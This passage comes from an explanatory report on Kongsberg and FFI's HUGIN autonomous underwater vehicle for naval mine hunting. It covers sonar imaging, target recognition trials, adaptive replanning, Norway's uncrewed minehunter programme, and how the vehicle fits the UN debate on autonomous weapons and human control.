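Sæbø reports that the later HISAS 1032 produces images with a resolution of 4 by 4 centimetres. A one-metre mine therefore spans about 25 image cells in each direction, enough to show its outline. The sonar also has receivers at two heights. The computer uses the small difference between their echoes to find the direction of the seabed, and from that makes a depth map with a resolution of 18 by 18 centimetres.

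Sharp images also depend on clean echoes and reliable processing. The naval HUGIN 1000 initially carried an American-made synthetic aperture sonar, the EdgeTech 4400, which had faults in its control system and processor and a design that limited image quality in difficult conditions. HUGIN's developers wrote in Marine Technology Magazine (2005) that Norwegian coastal waters are among the hardest in the world for this kind of sonar, and that reaching an acceptable standard took substantial work. HUGIN's small size and closeness to the seabed therefore solved only part of the problem of searching for mines in fjords. FFI and Kongsberg had been developing their own sonar, HISAS, since 2001, and had delivered around 20 production systems by 2019.

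### Automatic target recognition

A long mission produces far more images than people can easily examine. In one simple method of finding mines, a computer slides a template across each image. The template has a bright part for the echo from the mine's body and a dark part behind it for the shadow. The computer marks places where the image is much brighter under the bright part than under the dark part, and another program scores each marked place by its size and contrast.

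HUGIN's current software, SITAR, also recognises particular types of mine. Kongsberg developed it with FFI, building on work that began in the mid-1990s. It can process images and list targets during a mission, or help analysts afterwards. Engineers train it on specific mine types and add new ones by retraining it under controlled conditions, according to Kongsberg's *Safer, faster, and more effective mine countermeasures operations*. Retraining presumably requires sonar images of the new mine, or realistic simulations.

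Unfamiliar mines, especially homemade ones, are therefore an obvious weakness for the software. It can also miss a familiar mine that lies among rocks, has sunk into mud, or appears in a poor image. Rocks, debris and even fish cause false alarms. A lower confidence threshold catches more mines but produces more false alarms, which take time to photograph. A higher threshold saves time, but HUGIN never goes back to look at a mine that scores below it.

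One of Sæbø's slides shows four objects labelled Rockan 81%, Manta 99%, Manta 63% and Cylinder 99%. Rockan and Manta are types of mine that lie on the seabed. Each percentage is the software's confidence in that one classification. It does not measure how often the software is right or what share of mines it finds. To measure that share, researchers would have to test the software on many mines in known positions and count the misses.

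Kongsberg writes that SITAR recognises mines with "high accuracy" but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. FFI has published counts for a different method, change detection, which compares new sonar images with old ones to find objects that have appeared since. It suits harbours and shipping lanes that a navy has mapped in peacetime, and it can find mines of unknown types.

*Automated Change Detection in Streaming SAS Imagery* (Midtgaard, 2018) describes a test of automated change detection with a HUGIN in an Italian bay in September 2014. After a first survey, the researchers laid six dummy mines, two mine-sized rocks and some smaller objects on the seabed. They surveyed the bay again one and three days after the first survey. The software found all eight mine-sized objects both times. Across 70 separate views of those objects, it missed an object in only one view, where the old and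 new images barely overlapped.

On single passes, the software also raised 53 false alarms in the first repeat survey and 187 in the second. Most seemed to be dense schools of fish near the bottom, which produced a bright echo and a shadow much like a mine's. The second survey covered about 2.5 times the area and probably included more fish. The software then combined the views from different lines and rejected objects that did not reappear in the same place. This removed all the false alarms except one unknown object, possibly an old fishing net.

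The result is impressive, but six dummy mines are too few to establish a detection rate. A system that found only 60% of such mines would still find all six about one time in twenty. The method also correctly reported both rocks as new, but someone would still have had to identify them. The surveys were days apart, whereas a navy might have to use images more than a year old.

### Changing the search during the mission

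Operators usually set the distance between search lines from how far they expect the sonar to produce good images. Suppose they expect 150 metres on each side and space the lines 300 metres apart. If good images reach only 100 metres, HUGIN leaves a 100-metre strip unsearched between each pair of lines, or a third of the area. If they reach farther than expected, the vehicle wastes time covering some ground twice.

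HUGIN can correct this during the dive by measuring coherence, which is how closely its receivers' echoes from the same patch of seabed match. Coherence falls when noise or unwanted reflections degrade the image. FFI has demonstrated HUGIN using this measurement to adjust the spacing between its search lines.

The seabed can hide mines even when the sonar images are good, so FFI's MCM Insite software also measures how complicated the image is, including the strong directional patterns that sand ripples make and the variation in brightness that rocks cause. It looks up these values in a table for the particular sonar system and type of mine, which FFI built from a large collection of sonar images with known results. The software then maps how well HUGIN has probably searched each part of the area.

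If the estimated performance is below a set threshold when HUGIN finishes its lines, it runs a second, perpendicular set. A mine that was hard to see among ripples from one direction may be clearer from another. If each pass had an independent 80% chance of finding a mine, two passes would find it 96% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because a buried mine is likely to stay hidden from both directions. Midtgaard's trial is consistent with some gain, since confidence scores were slightly higher in the survey with perpendicular lines, but that survey also recorded twice as many views of the objects.

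Sæbø writes that this lets a navy search with "a verified performance", which seems too strong. MCM Insite estimates the chance of finding a mine from earlier data, but cannot check whether HUGIN missed one. The estimate could be badly wrong for a type of mine or seabed that is not in the table. Using the estimate is still much better than assuming the sonar worked as planned.

FFI ran most of the process in one dive during MANEX'13, an exercise that NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation held off the Italian island of Elba from 30 September to 25 October 2013. HUGIN processed its sonar images, adjusted its line spacing, picked out mine-like objects, planned a new route and went back to photograph them. The objects it photographed included a dummy mine. Sæbø does not list the perpendicular lines among the steps of this dive, and FFI tested performance evaluation during a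 mission in 2018.

The Elba trial is good evidence that the parts work together, but Sæbø gives no count of the mines HUGIN found and missed. The method was still not in ordinary use six years after the trial, when Sæbø wrote that standard mine-hunting missions with AUVs followed a plan made in advance.

### What HUGIN has done for navies

The Norwegian Navy's interest in HUGIN dates from a demonstration on 6 December 2001. The team mounted a borrowed launching system on the minehunter KNM *Karmøy*, along with acoustic equipment from a naval warehouse. HUGIN sent live data to the ship at first, then continued on its own. According to FFI, the data downloaded after its recovery showed that it had automatically found all four dummy mines laid by the organisers. The test was easy by later standards, but the demonstration persuaded the Navy's leaders to equip *Karmøy* for HUGIN permanently.

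That work was finished in August 2002. Because HUGIN I had short endurance, the Navy used it mainly to gain experience and map important waters. In November it surveyed shipping routes in northern Norway, and the crew had depth maps on screen less than an hour after recovering the vehicle. The data went to a national mine warfare centre, where it could serve as a reference for later searches. In demonstrations for the Finnish Navy off Hanko, HUGIN mapped three square kilometres in about six hours while the ship lay at anchor outside the area and its crew slept.

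The HUGIN 1000 joined the ship *Karmøy* in early 2004 and completed 13 missions in a NATO winter exercise six weeks later. *Karmøy* then took it to the Baltic with NATO's northern mine countermeasures force. Tens of thousands of mines and other explosives from the 20th century remain in that sea, so searching there is a much more realistic test than searching for dummy mines.

In May and June 2005, HUGIN found two live mines off Latvia, Marine Technology Magazine reported. Its sonar data showed two mine-like objects, which divers confirmed were mines and which were later neutralised. The article does not specify whether software or a person first spotted them in the data. It also gives no figures for false contacts or for mines that other searchers found later, so the discovery shows that HUGIN can find real mines but not how reliably.

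In 2017 Norway ordered four more vehicles, which can dive to 3,000 metres, for 155 million kroner. The price included equipment for planning missions and analysing data. According to Naval Today's *Royal Norwegian Navy to get Hugin AUVs for mine countermeasure tasks*, it also covered launching systems for the minehunters and two more launching systems in mobile containers, so that other ships could carry HUGIN. The defence procurement agency described the purchase as part of a move from crewed minehunters to autonomous systems.

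Poland has put HUGIN on new minehunters. The first three ships of its Kormoran II class have the vehicle, according to YNF Publishers' *Kongsberg Maritime awarded with contract Remontowa Shipbuilding*, and three more are due to enter service with it in 2026 and 2027. The US Navy received its first HUGIN Superior after acceptance tests in early 2025, and mine countermeasures is one of several possible roles for it, according to Marine Technology News (2025). Sæbø's 2019 list of HISAS users also includes the Finnish Navy, the German defence ministry and the US Naval Oceanographic Office, but a navy can buy the sonar without using HUGIN for mine hunting.

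### Norway's uncrewed programme and the HUGIN Edge

Norway plans to replace its minehunters with uncrewed craft that people supervise from the shore or from a ship outside the minefield. Two uncrewed boats will pull a sweep, which imitates a passing ship to set off mines. HUGIN will map the seabed and examine suspicious objects, and another uncrewed boat will carry the weapon that destroys them. Kongsberg's *Maritime Mine Counter Measures* describes uncrewed boats that carry the underwater vehicles into the minefield and launch them there, so no crewed ship has to go near it.

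The government chose Kongsberg as main supplier in October 2023, with a total budget of 4.412 billion kroner, according to MilitaryLeak's *Norwegian Ministry of Defence Picks Kongsberg for $405 Million Next-Gen Unmanned Minehunters* (2023). The programme has since fallen behind its earlier timetable. In 2019 FFI expected the system to be partly operational in 2026 and fully operational in 2028, but in March 2026 it was still at the tender stage, according to *Forsvarsløftet*, a Norwegian government defence proposal to parliament. The government planned to sign a contract during 2026 and receive deliveries from 2028, so the system is unlikely to be fully operational that year. It is unclear whether the contract has been signed. The proposal prioritises bringing the system into service because the ports that would receive allied forces depend on it.

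Kongsberg's next mine-hunting vehicle, the HUGIN Edge, seems well suited to this plan. It can work from uncrewed boats, small vessels or the shore. Kongsberg's *HUGIN Edge* describes automated launch and recovery with wireless battery charging, so in principle the vehicle could make repeated dives without anyone on site to handle it. Kongsberg gives its endurance as 24 hours at 3.8 knots, enough for about 170 kilometres of search lines. Buyers could choose much of the equipment on earlier HUGINs, but the Edge has a fixed set, which Kongsberg says makes it more economical.

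When Kongsberg announced the Edge in 2022, it offered the vehicle for seabed surveys as well as mine hunting. It now describes the Edge as developed specifically for mine countermeasures, and expects to deliver the first vehicles in the first quarter of 2027. FFI's description of the Norwegian system mentions only HUGIN and does not specify whether the Navy will use the Edge, its existing vehicles or both.

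## Which decisions are left to the vehicle, and which should be

HUGIN can find a suspected mine, plan a route back to it and photograph it on its own, but a person has to destroy the mine. Whether a navy should leave each further decision to the vehicle depends on what happens if the software gets it wrong.

### Three levels of autonomy

Sæbø (2019) described three levels at which HUGIN can work in *AUV*, a talk at a subsea industry event. In supervised operation, a ship follows the vehicle and exchanges position updates, status reports and commands with it by sound. Under a fixed plan, the vehicle navigates alone along a route that people set before launch, and carries out preset emergency actions if something goes wrong. Under an adaptive plan, it changes its route in response to its surroundings, its own condition and its sensor data.

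Sæbø describes each level in only a few words. His descriptions and the way operators have used HUGIN suggest the following division of decisions.

| Decision | Supervised operation | Fixed plan | Adaptive plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search area | People, before launch | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Route | People, who can change it during the dive | People, before launch | Software, within limits set by people |
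| Contacts to inspect | People, during or after the dive | People, between dives | Software, using rules set by people |
| Moment to abort | People on the ship, or preset emergency rules | Preset emergency rules | Preset emergency rules, or a change of plan when the vehicle's condition changes |

At every level of autonomy, people choose the search area but leave part of the decision to abort to the vehicle, because it may be out of contact when a fault appears. They still have to choose an emergency response that suits the mission. Surfacing at once might save the vehicle on a commercial survey but expose it off an enemy coast.

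HUGIN steers itself even when a ship is supervising it, according to Richard Mills of Kongsberg, and the ship's main job is to improve the vehicle's position estimate. Mills says the vast majority of defence customers run their vehicles unsupervised, which means they can't notice and correct bad data or a fault during the dive.

Sæbø points out that with a fixed plan, operators know a mission's duration and coverage in advance, but not the quality of the data. If the vehicle adapts its plan to protect the quality, either the duration or the coverage becomes uncertain.

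Suppose a navy wants to search an area of 6 by 3 kilometres with lines 300 metres apart. HUGIN needs ten lines, or 60 kilometres, which takes a little over eight hours at 2 metres per second. If poor sonar conditions mean the lines must be 200 metres apart, it needs fifteen lines and twelve and a half hours. It can then either stay out four hours longer than planned or return on time with a third of the area unsearched. Someone has to decide before launch which would be worse, because the ship's crew and any vessels waiting to use the route have to plan for what HUGIN will do.

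### Is replanning different from following a plan?

Mills argues that true autonomy comes from learning from the environment, and that a vehicle following a mission plan is only working through a complicated "if – then" decision tree. His example of true autonomy is a demonstration in which HUGIN classified mine-like objects and then made a new plan to photograph the most important ones.

The example doesn't fit his definition very well. When HUGIN replans, its software applies thresholds to its contacts and its estimated search performance, and these are also "if – then" rules that engineers wrote before launch. The recognition software learned from earlier sonar images to tell mines from rocks, but neither FFI nor Kongsberg describes it as learning during a dive. Vehicles on fixed plans also respond to their sensors a little. Sæbø wrote in 2019 that existing AUVs basically ran pre-planned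 missions but could make simple manoeuvres to avoid collisions.

Replanning mostly just adds branches to the tree in the software, but the number of branches makes the mission much harder for the operator to check. An operator can check every leg of a fixed route on a chart. If HUGIN finds 20 contacts, it could visit them in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, and nobody knows before launch where the contacts will be. The operator can only approve the rules that will produce the route, and it takes many trials to find out how such rules behave.

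The word "autonomous" does little to distinguish these cases. In his talk, Sæbø labels the fixed plan "autonomous" on one slide and calls a pre-planned operation "non-autonomous" on another. Mills concludes that HUGINs are "truly autonomous", although he says most military ones follow a plan. The word also has commercial value, since one reason Sæbø gives for wanting autonomous systems is that "fancy" improves sales.

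The time a vehicle spends alone is also a poor guide to how much it decides for itself. A Kongsberg vice president told Ocean News that the company's HUGIN Endurance completed its multi-week mission in 2024 with "no human interaction". In less than 48 hours of that mission, it surveyed 36 square nautical miles (about 123 square kilometres) with its sonar. It also collected camera images and laser profiles from as little as 9 metres above the seabed.

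However, Kongsberg described a "complex mission plan" and did not report that the vehicle changed it, so HUGIN probably followed a very long fixed plan. The mission is good evidence that HUGIN's machinery and navigation can work for weeks without help, but weak evidence that the vehicle can make good choices when conditions change.

### Finding a mine and destroying it

In Norway's planned uncrewed system, HUGIN reports the positions and types of mines to a mother ship. An uncrewed boat then brings a single-use weapon, connected to the boat by an optical cable. An operator on the mother ship controls and fires the weapon, according to FFI, and divers may have to take over in complex situations. An optical cable can carry live pictures to the operator, and its drag matters much less for a weapon that only has to reach one known spot than for a vehicle on a long survey.

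This arrangement puts HUGIN outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. The legal scholar Sari (2026) quotes a shorter definition, which covers weapons that "select and engage" targets without human intervention. HUGIN can identify objects and select some of them to photograph, but it has no weapon to engage them with.

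The Norwegian system as a whole comes closer to the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, because it combines target-finding software with a weapon. It falls outside the definition because an operator fires the weapon. Under the draft text, a weapon can count as autonomous even if a person has set the type of target in advance, and even if it only destroys objects. In September 2026 the group's chair added that the definition depends on a system's capabilities, not its purpose, according to a United Nations transcript. If Norway automated the firing, the system would therefore probably meet the definition, even if it only attacked mines.

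That conclusion and the other applications to HUGIN below are inferences, because the UN and Red Cross documents in this debate discuss weapons or uncrewed vehicles in general rather than HUGIN specifically.

The mines come closer to the definition than HUGIN does. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) makes this point in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015). Once a navy has laid a contact mine, no person controls when it explodes or which ship sets it off. Governments agreed in 1907 that free-floating mines must disable themselves within an hour.

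HUGIN still influences the use of force, because the operator destroys mines that it has found. A commander may also use its results to declare a route safe. People are much more likely to catch a false detection than a missed mine. If HUGIN reports a rock as a mine, the operator may notice before firing, and otherwise wastes a weapon. If HUGIN misses a mine, people may never check that spot again.

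If ten mines lie in a channel and HUGIN has an independent 90% chance of reporting each one, it has a 35% chance of reporting all ten. In about two cases out of three, the operator could judge every reported contact correctly and still leave at least one mine behind.

### The case for giving the vehicle more to decide

UNIDIR names poor communication as one reason autonomy is attractive under water. Messages are hard to send, and a navy may prefer not to send any because an enemy could detect or jam them. This applies to HUGIN when it searches a minefield far from its ship. If it cannot get new instructions, it needs some way to deal with poor sonar conditions by itself.

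But the lack of communication is also UNIDIR's greatest concern, because orders can change or a war can end while a vehicle is out of contact. The concern is much weaker for an unarmed vehicle, which usually wastes only a dive if its search plan is outdated, than for an armed one, which could kill people. An unarmed vehicle could still cause a diplomatic incident if it kept mapping another country's waters after a ceasefire.

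Keeping crews out of minefields is a strong reason to use uncrewed vehicles, but not a reason to leave more decisions to them, since HUGIN keeps the crew just as far away when it follows a fixed plan. Bajon and Grand-Clément (2023), in *Uncrewed Maritime Systems*, warn that countries may use force more readily when they put none of their own people at risk. They classify mine countermeasures as defensive, so the warning applies less to HUGIN than to armed vehicles, though clearing mines can open the way for an attack as well as for a convoy.

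Speed is a better argument for adaptive plans in particular. With a fixed plan, the crew has to recover HUGIN, study the data, choose the contacts and launch it again to photograph them. At Elba in 2013, HUGIN analysed the data, chose the contacts and photographed them in one dive. The hours saved could matter if allied ships were waiting to enter a port.

The same argument gives little reason to automate the firing. Some naval weapons, such as the American Aegis system, are highly automated because they have to stop incoming missiles. A mine on the seabed stays where it is, so an operator usually has time to examine it.

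### Missed mines, misplaced trust and responsibility

HUGIN will miss some mines, but Sæbø's Oslo Fjord example suggests that crewed ships do too, so it is unreasonable to expect perfection from HUGIN before relying on it. To find out which misses fewer, a navy would have to send both over the same known mines.

Sæbø lists validation and error handling among the critical components of an autonomous vehicle, and getting enough representative training data among the challenges. Until there are better figures, it would be sensible for people to check the sonar images before they open a route, starting with the places where HUGIN estimates its own performance to be poor.

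People may also accept the software's answers without checking them, a tendency called automation bias. The GGE on LAWS draft calls for governments to reduce this bias as far as possible, and for understandable displays and training in what the system can and cannot do. A label such as "Manta 99%" could encourage the bias, because an operator might read it as a 99% chance that the object is a mine.

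People also make mistakes, especially after hours of looking at almost identical pictures of seabed, and Sæbø lists less routine work among the benefits of autonomy. Training can help operators question a misleading label, but an operator who sees only HUGIN's contacts will not see a mine that the software has missed. A navy could measure the problem by hiding images of known mines among those the software had passed as empty and counting how many its operators noticed.

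Responsibility is less clear when a ship hits a mine on a route that HUGIN has searched than when an operator fires a weapon. Under the draft text, people cannot transfer responsibility to machines, which rules out blaming the vehicle. But the fault could lie with the officer who declared the route safe, the operator who set the confidence threshold, or the engineers who trained the software.

Bajon and Grand-Clément note that uncrewed maritime systems have no legal definition of their own. UNIDIR explains that vessels have duties under the law of the sea, such as helping shipwrecked sailors, that a robot is unlikely to be able to carry out. Treating the robot as a weapon would make the people who deploy it clearly responsible, but HUGIN is unarmed. A navy could settle much of the question of responsibility internally by recording who set the thresholds and by requiring a named officer to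 accept the remaining risk before ships use the route.

These objections are more serious for decisions that can't be reversed. If HUGIN spaces its lines badly or photographs the wrong contact, the navy can send it down again, but it can't undo an explosion or the damage to a ship that hits a mine on a route declared safe. It therefore seems reasonable to let the vehicle choose its own path and which contacts to photograph, while people decide when to fire and when to declare a route safe.

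People would still have to limit the vehicle's choices. Under the 2025 draft, governments should ensure that an autonomous weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement. A similar rule for HUGIN might be read as forbidding replanning. In September 2026, Türkiye offered a looser reading of the later draft, under which a system could still act and navigate by itself within parameters a person had authorised. On that reading, HUGIN could move its search lines and choose contacts within its assigned area, but could not decide to search the next fjord.

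### From minehunters to submarines

Autonomy developed for mine hunting could also be used for spying or in armed vehicles. UNIDIR points out that militaries first developed uncrewed aircraft for surveillance and within years were using them for armed missions. HUGIN's navigation and route planning would be useful in a vehicle carrying explosives as well as in one carrying a camera. Bajon and Grand-Clément write that even an unarmed vehicle could damage seabed infrastructure.

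Spying is the more immediate possibility. Bahtic (2026), in *Kongsberg, Navantia ink MoU on autonomous underwater vehicles*, reported in November that Kongsberg and the Spanish shipbuilder Navantia had signed a memorandum of understanding to work on integrating HUGIN into conventional submarines, to strengthen them in anti-submarine warfare and intelligence operations. The agreement is not an order, and the announcement does not mention arming HUGIN. The interest in intelligence is not new, since Norway's military intelligence staff paid for HUGIN's predecessor.

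Launching HUGIN from a submarine would make its missions harder to observe, and UNIDIR warns that hidden underwater activity can make a tense situation less stable. Survey companies and navies use closely related HUGINs, so a country that found one near its coast might not be able to tell whether it was mapping a pipeline route or gathering intelligence. The law is also unsettled, particularly for military activities in a coastal state's exclusive economic zone, where that state controls resources such as fish and oil.

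Governments could restrict sales of the technology, but this would also affect the survey companies and scientists who use it. They could also regulate the weapon when someone adds one to the vehicle. The 2025 draft calls for governments to review any change to an existing autonomous weapon that significantly affects how it selects and engages targets. That would not clearly cover an unarmed vehicle being armed for the first time, although the draft also calls for a legal review of new weapons.

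Governments have not agreed on all of this. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, records objections to the final report that the experts adopted on 4 September 2026. France listed legal reviews of modified systems and limits on systems that change their own mission parameters among the missing elements. Brazil objected that the report had also lost its references to reliability and predictability. These provisions apply only to weapons, so none of them would restrict spying by an unarmed HUGIN.

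Norway has supported stricter rules for autonomous weapons while developing more autonomous minehunters. In *1C*, a 2023 statement at the UN, it called for "meaningful human control" over weapons with autonomous functions. Norway (2024) supported a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, and wanted the experts' text to be suitable for a binding agreement. Letting HUGIN plan its own search and having an operator fire the mine-disposal weapon are both consistent with this policy.

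The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants tighter limits. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A naval mine would presumably qualify, so even these proposals might permit automated mine disposal. But the ICRC also wants human control, predictable target recognition and testing in realistic, varied conditions. Without published detection and false-alarm rates, outsiders cannot judge whether HUGIN's software would be reliable enough.

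In November 2026 the countries in the weapons convention agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Norway was not among the seven countries that had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, although it had said in 2025 that the conference should move towards negotiations. Norway also expects the first deliveries of its uncrewed mine-hunting system in 2028, so its Navy may have to settle its own rules for HUGIN before any international ones exist.
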